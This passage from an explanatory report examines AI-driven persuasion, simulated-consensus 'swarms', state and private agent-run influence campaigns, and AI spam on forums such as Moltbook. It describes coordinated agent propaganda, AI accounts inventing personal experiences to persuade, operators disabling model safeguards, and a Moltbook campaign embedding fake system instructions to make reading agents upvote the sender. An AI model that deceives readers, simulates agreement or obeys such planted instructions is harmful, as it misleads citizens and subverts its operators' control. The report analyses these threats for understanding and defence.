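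Covert persuasion also had drawbacks. Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, and the bookshop chatbot became less persuasive when it had to hide its sales pitch.

### What changes when people know

Telling readers only that an AI wrote a political message seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read messages about policies with an AI label, a human label or no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. Of the readers who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

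Lin and colleagues told their participants that they were talking to an AI, and it still changed their minds. But the participants didn't know that the AI was meant to persuade them. A press release from Nature Asia (2025) says they did, but the study's own supplementary information says that the researchers described the AI as neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards.

Knowing an agent's political slant matters more than knowing that it is an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people discussed common economic misconceptions with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view held by most economists. It was less persuasive when people had first heard that it was politically biased. A label such as "this account works for a pesticide lobby" would therefore probably protect readers from a political agent better than "this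 account is an AI".

Arguments from personal experience are an important exception. The messages in the labelling study were about policies, which readers could judge without knowing anything about the author's life, but many of the Zurich comments relied on experiences that no AI can have had. The software developer Simon Willison recalls an AI account that Meta ran in Facebook groups, which claimed to have a child in a New York programme for gifted pupils. Meta had labelled the account as an AI, so anyone who read the label could see that the child didn't exist. A label on the accounts that posed as survivors of sexual assault would also have shown readers who saw it that those experiences were invented.

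*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that a bot introduced a wider range of arguments into political discussions even when it was openly labelled as AI. The University of Zurich's political science department partly funded the study. It doesn't answer the other team's question about covert agents, but it shows that some research on AI in online debate can be done without deception.

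### What one reader stands to lose

Suppose Tom posts that his county should limit pesticide spraying. Dana, who now works for a pesticide lobby, replies that the limits would ruin small farms, and Tom changes his mind. He may be better informed than before if her claims are accurate and she hasn't left out the other side, though a lobby's agent probably would leave it out.

If Tom votes against the limits and they would have done some good, his neighbours lose too, including those who have never visited the forum. His own vote will usually do him little harm, because one vote rarely decides anything. He could be hurt more personally if Dana had invented a trauma to win him over and he had confided one of his own in return. No study has measured this kind of distress. The Zurich ethics committee thought the risk minimal, but one of the forum's moderators told Ho that he felt violated.

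A reply can reach people other than the person it answers. The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, which Reddit awards largely for upvotes, so other readers evidently saw and liked the comments. Nobody knows whether the comments also changed those readers' minds.

Much of the damage to Tom's opinion would probably fade. If he reacted like the average person in the contest with the debaters, his opinion would shift by about 13 points out of 100, and about 2 points of that shift would remain the following year. That wouldn't help if he had voted in the meantime, so a reply in the week before an election is more worrying than the same reply a year earlier.

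There is strong evidence that AI can change the opinions people report, at least in conversations they have agreed to have. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour, such as signing petitions and giving money. But the effects on opinions and actions may be unrelated, so Tom's new opinion may be a poor guide to his vote. None of these experiments tested whether a hidden agent's forum post changed how anyone voted.

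## Networks of political agents and what they have achieved

So far Dana has had to persuade Tom by herself, with an argument he can question. The pesticide lobby that runs her could create nine more accounts, including a fruit grower, a retired chemistry teacher and a mother of two. When Dana writes that limits on spraying would ruin small farms, the grower replies "same here, we'd be gone in a year" and the others add a line or two of their own. Tom now sees ten people who all agree and don't appear to know each other.

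### Why agreement counts as evidence

Tom would be right to take ten independent people seriously. Suppose he has no idea whether the limits would ruin farms, and that members who look into such questions reach the right answer 60% of the time. Each independent opinion then multiplies the odds by 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. One member's opinion should make him 60% confident, five in agreement 88%, and ten 98%, even if none of them gives a reason.

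This only works if the ten made up their minds separately. If one honest person wrote all ten posts, Tom has heard one opinion and should be 60% confident. If a lobby wrote them, he has learned nothing, because the lobby would have posted the same thing whatever the facts were. The thread looks the same to him in all three cases.

A network can therefore shift opinion without a persuasive argument, which the single agents in the Zurich experiment could not do. It is also harder to counter, because refuting Dana's claim about small farms doesn't change the number of people who seem to believe it. Real readers don't do this arithmetic. Some discount whatever strangers say online, and a thread in which everybody agrees may look suspicious.

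### The argument about AI swarms

The best-known warning about simulated agreement is a policy article in Science with 22 authors. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared objective while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions as they go. The agents also need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. The core of the argument has five steps:

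1. Operators can now build such swarms at low cost.
2. Platforms will struggle to distinguish a swarm from a real crowd.
3. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it.
4. A swarm can therefore shift opinion by simulating agreement.
5. Democracies rely on citizens judging independently, so enough simulated agreement would damage their decisions.

Schroeder and colleagues cite recent research on groups of agents that plan and communicate with each other. They expect that one operator could run thousands of personas and test huge numbers of message variants, keeping the ones people respond to. The agents could also stay in a community for years and slowly change how its members talk.

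The second step depends on the fact that platforms usually find coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. Agents can vary their slang, profile pictures and posting times. But an operator who makes ten accounts look unrelated must still get them all to promote the same message, so some similarity must remain.

The argument depends most on its third step, which has the least support. Schroeder and colleagues write that citizens update their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence", but they cite no experiment for this. People plausibly do this to some extent. Whether a swarm would achieve much depends on how far they do it in response to anonymous accounts, on a subject they already have views about.

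The last step draws on the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's guesses can beat an expert's. This happens because independent people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A swarm removes this benefit if it gets many of them to make the same mistake, and the effect is worse if the people it has convinced repeat the claim to others.

The article also describes dangers that don't depend on simulated agreement. A swarm could harass a journalist with thousands of tailored insults until she stops writing. It could also fill the web with text that AI companies later use to train their models. This would affect chatbots' answers more slowly than planting a forum post for them to find. Schroeder and colleagues believe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network already publishes text for this purpose, because it copies articles across hundreds of websites that almost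 no people visit.

They call these harms "conditional claims that may materialize" and expect platforms that reward engagement to be the most vulnerable. They also mention trends in the other direction, such as people moving to smaller communities and becoming more sceptical of unverified posts.

### Fifty agents in a simulated network

Researchers at the University of Southern California and their colleagues tested part of the first step in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025). They built a simulated social network modelled on X with 50 agents, all running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They told ten agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only those ten knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 agents leaned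 toward the campaign's politics and half against.

The researchers ran three versions of the campaign, three times each, for 50 rounds. In the first version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also proposed strategies every five rounds, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a shared plan.

| What the campaign agents had | Share of their re-shares that went to each other | Original posts containing the hashtag | Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post |
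|---|---|---|---|
| A shared goal | 82% | 42% | 0.75 |
| A goal and a list of teammates | 96% | 47% | 1.02 |
| A goal, a list and regular planning | 94% | 54% | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues stress that a list of teammates worked nearly as well as regular planning. One agent explained a re-share by noting that the post "has already gained engagement from several teammates". The first row is at least as striking, because campaign agents given only a common goal already made 82% of their re-shares from each other's posts. Random re-sharing would have produced about 18%, since each agent had nine teammates among 49 other agents. An operator apparently doesn't have to organise the agents much, perhaps because they can find each other's posts through the hashtag.

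The effect on the ordinary agents is less clear. They re-shared more campaign posts when the campaign was better organised, but they did not comment more often, and the campaign's audience did not become more varied. The hashtag figure in the first version varied so much between runs that its rise from 42% to 54% could be due to chance.

More importantly, the ordinary agents were language models too. Using a hashtag has no consequences for them, and the paper cautions that adopting it need not mean endorsing the campaign. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that the team later expanded the simulation to 500 agents and got consistent results, but a larger simulation still can't show what people would do.

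Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that the threat is "already technically possible". That is a fair description of the coordination. The simulation gives less support to the claim that swarms will be hard to spot, because the campaign agents' posts were far more alike than the ordinary agents' (about 0.9 on a similarity measure, compared with about 0.6). But the researchers hadn't asked the agents to avoid looking alike, and a real operator presumably would.

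### Agent-run campaigns tied to Iran, China and Israeli firms

Six months after Ballon's article, the New York Times described campaigns of this kind on real platforms. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report that Iran, China and groups in Israel built agents from Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. US officials said this was one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of a campaign, and that in most cases their operators had switched off the models' safeguards.

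*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the article, describes the Iranian campaign in the most detail. Investigators concluded that the campaign was state-backed. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, spread memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers.

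Investigators traced two other campaigns to private companies in Israel. One came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents commented on posts about the upcoming Israeli election and published content for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

IntelEye says this was research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked and the agents had little success getting engagement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. Posting on both sides is more consistent with a test than with an attempt to help one candidate, but it could also have been meant to inflame the argument. Either way, people who read the comments during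 an election campaign were misled about who wrote them.

Much of this account depends on unnamed officials, but Meta said in August that it had seen Iranian and Israeli campaigns using AI. It called the automation a "technically significant development" but gave no details. The evidence that such networks exist is therefore reasonably good. The same officials and researchers called the campaigns crude, and nobody has published a measurement of the campaigns' effect on people's opinions.

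### OpenAI's reports and the Breakout Scale

OpenAI publishes more detailed accounts of individual campaigns, because it can see what the people running them asked ChatGPT to do. It rates some of them on the Breakout Scale, which the disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo, who later worked at OpenAI, designed for the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale has six levels:

| Level | How far the campaign has spread |
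|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on each of several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into the mainstream news |
| 5 | Repeated by prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

OpenAI's reports of June, August and October 2026 describe five campaigns and rate four of them:

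| Campaign | Report | Likely origin | Main method | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | June | China | Comments and images about electricity prices | None given |
| Tech and Tariffs | June | China | Comments and cartoons against US trade and technology policy | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | August | Russia | A fake think tank | 3 (lower end) |
| Bogus Bylines | October | Iran | Articles by invented journalists | 4 |
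| Dark Clark | October | Russia | A front organisation and faked recordings | 5 |

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers the first two. The people behind Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising household bills, often linking to genuine news stories. One of their planning documents explained how to simulate agreement by building believable Facebook personas from everyday life and having them interact in ways that looked natural. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign spread beyond its own accounts.

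The fake think tank in the August report was more elaborate. It claimed famous scholars such as Noam Chomsky as experts and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), 34 of 36 sampled articles on its website were copied from elsewhere, and one on migration carried the name of an Australian food scientist. The think tank denies being illegitimate. Fortune found that one listed author didn't know it was using her name, and that others had died before it was founded. Few people saw its posts on most platforms, though related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

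Operation Dark Clark, one of the two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, involved a supposed research centre in Latin America with an invented director, "Mia Clark". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know that Russians were behind it. The campaign also released faked recordings, including one during protests in Bolivia in May in which a water company employee said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

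*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) links the high ratings of the two October campaigns to fact-checks and official denials of this kind. A denial shows that officials noticed a story and thought it worth answering, but not how many people believed it. The denial may also have stopped some people from believing the story.

Bogus Bylines shows the same limit of the scale. Its seven or more invented journalists placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. This was enough to reach level 4, although Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Because the scale measures where a message has spread, a story read by 200 people in a minor newspaper can rank above a post debated by a million people on one platform.

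None of the five campaigns is known to have used a network of agents that posted on their own. People asked ChatGPT for comments, pictures or logos, and the Data Center Bandwagon team also asked for code to automate logins and manage accounts. Dark Clark's operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The highest-rated campaign relied more on human employees and faked audio than on any simulated crowd.

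### OpenAI as a target

The Tech and Tariffs network targeted OpenAI itself. From late 2025, a group of X accounts posted variations on the claim that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data and that this had harmed their lives. OpenAI says this was entirely false. It found no evidence that the claims spread beyond X or that any genuine account with a large audience repeated them.

OpenAI connected these accounts to the campaign because they repeatedly interacted with accounts that had posted text from its models, and because both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. It did not find them through their use of ChatGPT, since none of them seems to have posted such text. The links between the two groups are reasonable evidence of coordination. X had also suspended all the accounts that quoted the post, apparently without prompting from OpenAI.

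Still, OpenAI has a commercial interest in both June cases. One campaign attacked its reputation for keeping data safe, and the other opposed the data centres it needs. Many Americans object to data centres for their own reasons, and a report about Chinese accounts could make them look like dupes. OpenAI acknowledges that the debate is legitimate and that the campaign exploited existing concerns. An outside investigator would be a better judge of such cases, but only OpenAI has the chat records.

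### Fake videos before the 2026 midterms

In September 2026 the Russian-linked bot network Matryoshka began a campaign aimed at the US midterm elections of 3 November. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos with CNN's logo in which fake celebrities called Democrats criminals and urged people not to vote for them. The article's information came from Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots.

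A month later, Bloomberg reported that Russian operatives were using many bots to inflate the view counts of false posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) recounts that AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and others had been appearing on X since early September, and that scores of other clips falsely accused Democratic candidates of corruption. This appears to be the same wave of videos.

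Inflating a video's view count simulates attention rather than agreement, and a simple script can do it without a language model. A high count makes the video look worth watching and may lead the platform to recommend it to more people. Fake views also make the campaign's reach harder to measure. Neither a researcher nor the official in Moscow who is paying for the views can tell whether 500,000 of them represent half a million people or a few hundred people and many bots.

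### Small reach, or only the failures?

Almost everything researchers have measured about these campaigns suggests they reach few people and persuade fewer. Most of the campaigns that OpenAI tracks rate a 1 or 2. The best historical evidence comes from Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023), who studied the Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran during the 2016 US election. According to Schroeder and colleagues' summary, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and the study detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Eady and colleagues also found that the people who saw the most were strong Republicans, many of whom presumably already opposed Hillary Clinton.

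A rough calculation puts the Iranian network's gain at about 800 votes across the United States. It assumes that all of the network's nearly 80,000 followers were American voters, and that following it had the same effect as eight weeks with the covert political chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested, which produced a statistically insignificant gain of 1 percentage point. The true figure could be higher, because the network's comments also reached people who didn't follow it, or lower, because many followers may have been bots or foreigners.

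Schroeder and colleagues accept the 2016 result but think it is a poor guide to the future, because human staff are slow and expensive and can't test many versions of a message. Agents would remove those limits. They may not solve the distribution problem, since a thousand more accounts that only sympathisers read would not reach anyone new. Agents might reach new people by joining existing communities under believable personas, which nobody had a cheap way to do in 2016.

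The other reply is that investigators catch only crude campaigns. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, 90 crude and 10 skilled, and investigators catch half of the crude ones but only one in twenty of the skilled ones. On average, they would catch 45 crude campaigns and 0.5 skilled ones. Skilled campaigns would be 10% of all campaigns but about 1% of those in published reports. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how much the reports could underrepresent skilled campaigns.

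There are good reasons to think investigators miss some campaigns. OpenAI can read only the requests sent to its own models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Times that an operator can run an open model on private hardware, where no company can shut it down, and the agent networks in the Times report used such models. Dark Clark is a partial example of a campaign that worked before anyone identified it. According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), nobody had previously attributed the activity to Russia, and it came to light because the operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, a mistake more careful operatives would have avoided.

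The published cases aren't a random sample of the ones that companies catch, either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel that the company has found, not as typical misuse. This selection has the opposite effect, making the campaigns that companies catch look more impressive than they usually are.

To change many minds, a campaign would have to put its message in front of many people, including journalists, researchers and rival politicians with reason to investigate. Somebody would probably notice the message, even if nobody could prove who was behind it. It seems more plausible that a campaign could succeed undetected on a small scale, such as in a county vote on pesticide limits where a few hundred votes decide the result and no professional investigator is watching.

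Opinions and votes may also be the wrong things to measure. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the Internet Research Agency wanted to spread distrust as well, and that some operators may welcome exposure, because news that fake accounts are everywhere makes people doubt the real ones. If so, every report about a failed campaign helps that campaign a little. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. It is still open, although the evidence so far points to small effects at the national level.

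### Why the law is more lenient about politics

If Dana invents a customer's story to sell a hive monitor in the United States, her operator probably breaks the Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews. That rule is about consumer reviews and testimonials, so it doesn't apply when she invents a farmer's story to defeat a limit on pesticides. No federal law of similar breadth covers hidden sponsors in political discussion.

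The difference comes largely from the First Amendment. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that advertising has constitutional protection only if it is lawful and not misleading. Political speech gets much stronger protection, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the court refused to treat a statement as unprotected merely because it was false. The court also protected anonymous political speech in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), siding with a woman fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

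One reason for the difference is that a government can be trusted more to judge claims about hive monitors than claims about itself. Officials with the power to punish political falsehoods would be tempted to use it against their critics. The court has also reasoned that sellers can easily check facts about their own products, and that the profit motive will keep them advertising even under strict rules. A citizen with an unpopular opinion has no such incentive and may stay quiet.

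Some laws apply to political agents. Federal law bars foreigners from spending money to influence American elections, and people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government generally have to register. But an operator in Tehran is unlikely to be punished under either rule. California's bot law covers bots that deceive people in order to influence a vote. The federal requirement to say who paid for a political message applies online mainly when someone has paid to place it, so it generally doesn't cover free forum posts.

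These reasons justify protecting what Dana says, and perhaps her operator's anonymity, better than they justify protecting the other nine accounts, because the woman with the leaflets didn't pretend to be ten women. Under a rule against one operator posing as many independent people, officials would have to decide only whether the accounts had a common source, not whether pesticide limits ruin farms. Schroeder and colleagues favour this approach for platforms, which are private companies and can already ban such accounts under their own rules. A law like this would still be risky, because genuine campaigners also coordinate. A church group whose members all post the same objection on the same evening can look much like a swarm, and they might have to prove to the government that they are real.

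## Spam: unwanted content and the cost of attention

Suppose Dana's latest operator sells phone cases and has her post the same link in forty threads on the beekeeping forum. Her profile now identifies her as an AI and names the shop. The cases are real, fit, and sell at the advertised price. The posts mislead nobody, but members still have good reason to want them removed, because they came to the forum to read about beekeeping.

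Spam is content that people didn't ask for and that has nothing to do with the community it appears in. Almost every forum post is unsolicited, but people who join a beekeeping forum have agreed to read about beekeeping, including posts that turn out to be dull or wrong. Relevance can therefore be treated as a sign of consent. A community can also agree to see other content, for instance by opening a weekly thread for offers, where ads for phone cases would be welcome.

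In Al-Lawati and colleagues' list of aims, a spam agent tries to seem helpful, so it does hide something. A disguised advertisement usually fails once readers recognise it, but spam does harm even when it fools no one, because recognising it takes time.

### Why a spammer needs so few buyers

Spam is profitable when the chance that a message leads to a sale, multiplied by the profit on a sale, is greater than the cost of sending the message. Suppose it costs 80 dollars to send an advertisement to a million people, and each sale brings a profit of 20 dollars. Four sales cover the cost, so a campaign with five buyers makes money even if the other 999,995 people ignore it. If each of them spends three seconds on the message, they lose about 833 hours in total. The spammer doesn't pay for that time, and so has little reason to send fewer messages or choose recipients more carefully.

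Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that email spam cost American firms and consumers almost 20 billion dollars a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about 200 million dollars worldwide. Spam therefore cost others about 100 dollars for every dollar it earned. The true ratio was probably higher, since the costs are for one country and the revenue is for the whole world. In an earlier version of the paper, Reiley and Rao calculated that the ratio was three times as high as for car theft.

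Language models make it cheap to produce the varied, conversational messages that once needed a human writer. They don't help spammers much with sending the same advertisement a million times, which was already almost free, and having a model write a million different ones costs more.

One forum post can reach everybody who opens the thread, so a spammer needs fewer messages than with email. But a moderator who deletes that post protects every later reader.

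### What platforms remove and who does the work

Reddit says that moderators, its staff and the posters themselves took down 154 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025. That total includes more than spam, which made up 54% of what the staff removed. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that the company now blocks 23 million views of spam a day. If each view would have taken three seconds, this saves readers about 19,000 hours a day.

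Published figures for spam on Reddit are hard to reconcile. Reddit says it catches 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day, which would come to about 4.5 million in six months. Stan Ventures, a marketing company, says Reddit removed more than 40 million pieces of spam and manipulated content in the first six months of 2025. The two figures presumably measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether spam is growing.

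They also don't separate AI-written spam from the rest. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI-generated, but that estimate is too old to be much use now. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. That estimate covers web pages rather than forum posts. AI-written text is also often not spam, as when someone has a chatbot translate their notes. The amount of AI-generated spam on large platforms is therefore unknown.

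Volunteers do much of the work of removing spam. *The Gray Area* (2026) cites a 2022 estimate that unpaid moderation on Reddit was worth at least $3.4 million a year. The estimate is too old to show how much work AI has added.

*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), based on interviews with 15 Reddit moderators, notes that simple rules for spotting AI-generated posts catch only a small portion of them. In *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era*, Boran (2026) summarises the moderators' worries as a "triple threat" to the quality of posts, the social life of a community and its governance. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), a moderator admits that they cannot say for certain whether the content they moderate comes from people or AI.

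An operator can produce a plausible post in seconds, but a moderator may need minutes to check the account's history. At two minutes each, thirty suspicious posts a day take an hour of a moderator's free time, even if all of them are harmless.

### The 10a Labs study of Moltbook

*When Agents Talk*, a 10a Labs study, covers 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published on Moltbook from 28 January to 13 February 2026. A language model first separated out the benign posts, then sorted the rest into three classes. A post that fitted more than one class went into the most severe.

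| Class | What it includes | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary discussion | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic | Harassment, insults and hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | Covert pressure, such as false authority, urgency or appeals to fear | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, malware and theft of credentials | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, with no class assigned | | 513 | 0.22% |

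The last four rows add up to 18.28%, the study's main figure for the share of posts that were harmful. About 70% of those posts are in the manipulative class, which the researchers caution may be too broad. When human experts reviewed about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often about this class. It includes "anti-human" rhetoric, for example, which on Moltbook may just be an agent playing a part. Without the manipulative class, the harmful share falls to about 5%. The malicious class is more reliable, because a cybersecurity expert also reviewed those posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 27.6% of a larger set of Moltbook posts and comments as harmful, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on the sample and the classifier.

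The paper has no class for spam, and a single off-topic greeting would count as benign. It separately describes two spam campaigns, both from 31 January. The first consisted of 5,295 posts with a slogan that began "Karma for Karma" and included "No more humans". One post appeared early in the morning, apparently as a test. That afternoon, 199 followed within one minute, and 4,999 appeared at 16:06.

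The second campaign had 1,884 posts that began "Hello all! happy to be here" and contained text disguised as system instructions, meant to make any agent that read it upvote and follow the sender. Two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, posted everything in both campaigns, so one operator was probably responsible. If the model classed all 7,179 posts as harmful, as the researchers' description suggests, that operator produced in a single day about 17% of the study's harmful posts.

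These campaigns needed very little AI, since a short script could have done the posting. The researchers attribute them to people who posted through Moltbook's programming interface before the site introduced its verification test.

Few readers would scroll past 5,000 posts, which would take just over four hours at three seconds each. An agent that fetches only the 25 newest posts, like those in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, would have seen only the slogan immediately after the flood. But at Moltbook's average rate during the study, about nine new posts a minute, other posts would have pushed the slogan off the list within about three minutes.

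A slower campaign would have been disruptive for longer. If the operator had spread the same 4,999 posts over nine hours, the posts would have filled about half of that list the whole time.

### How volume gives spam away

De Marzo and colleagues had to remove spam from their Moltbook data before studying it. Some threads had suspiciously regular comment counts, such as 505 or 1,005, which came from limits on how fast a program could post. The researchers looked for these threads by checking whether fewer than half of the comments had unique text and whether there was less than one distinct account for every five comments. They found 33,578 flooded posts, which made up only 0.8% of all posts but held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all those stored.

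Language models make the first check much less useful. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) explains that repetition and awkward wording came from the templates and weak paraphrasing software available to operators, and were never essential to bots. The paper cites similar evidence from phishing, including an AI system whose messages evaded business filters 99% of the time in its developer's own tests.

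An operator can defeat the second check by using more accounts. In the 10a Labs study, two accounts posted a trading scam about 200 times, which a simple count would expose. But 112 accounts posted a set of cryptocurrency scam links about 112 times in total, judging by the study's percentages. That averages about one post per account, so counting posts by author would not expose them.

Readers can still recognize spam by its irrelevance, but a model can disguise that too. Dana could answer a question about winter losses with four accurate sentences about mites, then mention that she photographs her hives and link to the phone case she uses. The wording is new each time and most of the reply is on topic, so members have to read to the end to discover its purpose. If this takes 20 seconds instead of three, reading 5,000 such replies would take nearly 28 hours. This disguise may also explain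 why the detector that Al-Lawati and colleagues built often mistook spam for an organic contribution.

The disguise also makes spamming harder for the operator, because Dana can write such a reply only where it fits and each account needs a believable history. Spam that sounds helpful should therefore be rarer than the old kind, but take longer to recognise. Nobody has measured which kind wastes more time overall.

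The evidence from Moltbook is mixed on whether readers' votes catch what software misses. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten authors, most of them usually off topic, wrote 141,258 harmful items, a fifth of the site's total. These items received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. The upvotes are weak evidence of approval, because the items averaged less than one vote each and most probably got no reaction.

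In *Agents in the Wild*, posts about cryptocurrency scored 34.3 on average, compared with 96.3 for other posts, but drew 35% more comments. Many of them came from a coordinated campaign to create tokens. The comparison is rough because the researchers identified cryptocurrency posts by keywords that included "MOLT", which is also part of the site's name. Most voters were agents, so neither result shows whether people would vote spam down.

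### Is spam the least serious of the four?

One spam message clearly does less harm to one person than wasting 200 dollars or losing a password. The reader is annoyed for three seconds and can move on.

Some people like mass-produced AI content, commonly called "AI slop". *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) analysed online discussions of slop and counted 25 expressions of concern about risks to society, including the worry that it crowds out genuine creators, and 68 expressions of enjoyment. Someone who chooses to watch silly AI videos has consented to them, so the videos aren't spam to that person.

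Two moderators quoted in Kowatek's *Reddit mods are fighting to keep AI slop off subreddits*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, disagree about AI content, perhaps because what counts as spam depends on the forum. One says that people post AI content almost entirely to promote themselves or make money. The other moderates r/wallpaper, which allows AI images, and welcomes them. An AI-made wallpaper is on topic there, but it would be spam on a forum for landscape photographers.

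The total time that thousands of readers lose to spam is only a weak reason to take it more seriously, because each reader loses just seconds and would not remember the loss the next day.

Crowding out is a better reason for concern, because people lose the discussion itself. Suppose the beekeeping forum gets 30 genuine threads a day, and members usually look at the newest 20. If spammers add 270 threads, only two of those 20 will be genuine on average. A beginner's question about a dying hive may then go unanswered. If experienced members start visiting less often as a result, later questions are even less likely to get answers, and deleting the spam won't necessarily bring those members back.

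Evidence that this happens is limited. Two people interviewed for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* said that if they couldn't distinguish AI answers from human ones, they might as well ask an AI directly. That is a reason to leave a forum, but it concerns AI answers in general and comes from a small study. The flooded threads on Moltbook are evidence against it. Half of the stored comments were in 0.8% of the posts, so nearly all the other threads were unaffected by the spam.

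Spam may look mild partly because so many people work to keep it out. Rao and Reiley note that email spam would have cost much more if firms had not spent money blocking it. Reddit can afford automated filters, but a small beekeeping forum with two volunteer moderators may not be able to. A month of spam could plausibly harm the forum more than one hidden promoter who otherwise gives good advice.

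### Laws and platform rules

The main American law on spam is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which covers commercial email. It mainly requires senders to be honest about who they are and what the message is about, and to offer a way to opt out, but it doesn't require the recipient's consent. In *Facebook v. MaxBounty* (2011), a federal court in California accepted that the law can cover messages within a social network, including posts on users' walls. It is much less clear whether it covers a reply in an open forum thread, which isn't addressed to anyone in particular. European rules generally require consent for marketing by electronic mail, but their application to public posts is similarly unclear.

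Consumer protection law and California's bot law apply to deception, so they wouldn't stop Dana from posting honest links under an openly labelled account. The law mostly lets platforms decide what to do about such posts and makes it easier for them to remove the posts. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms that act in good faith to remove material they consider objectionable. The European Union's Digital Services Act normally requires a platform to give its reasons for removing a post, but makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content".

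Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, filed in California in 2024, explains that for some violations a user may get a warning, then suspensions of three and seven days, then a permanent ban. Reddit also expects volunteer moderators to make a "concerted effort" to remove and report content that breaks its rules. According to PPC Land, Reddit announced an "App" label for automated accounts in April 2026, and Engadget reports that suspicious accounts must now verify that they are human. A label would tell members that Dana is automated, but posts about phone cases would still be off-topic in a beekeeping community.

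A ban also has little effect on an operator with a thousand spare accounts, unless accounts are expensive to replace. In the earlier example, a spammer who paid 80 dollars to reach a million people needed four buyers, at 20 dollars a sale, to break even. If each new account instead costs a dollar and lasts ten posts before a moderator bans it, each post costs ten cents, and the spammer needs one buyer for every 200 posts.

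## Getting people and agents to reveal information

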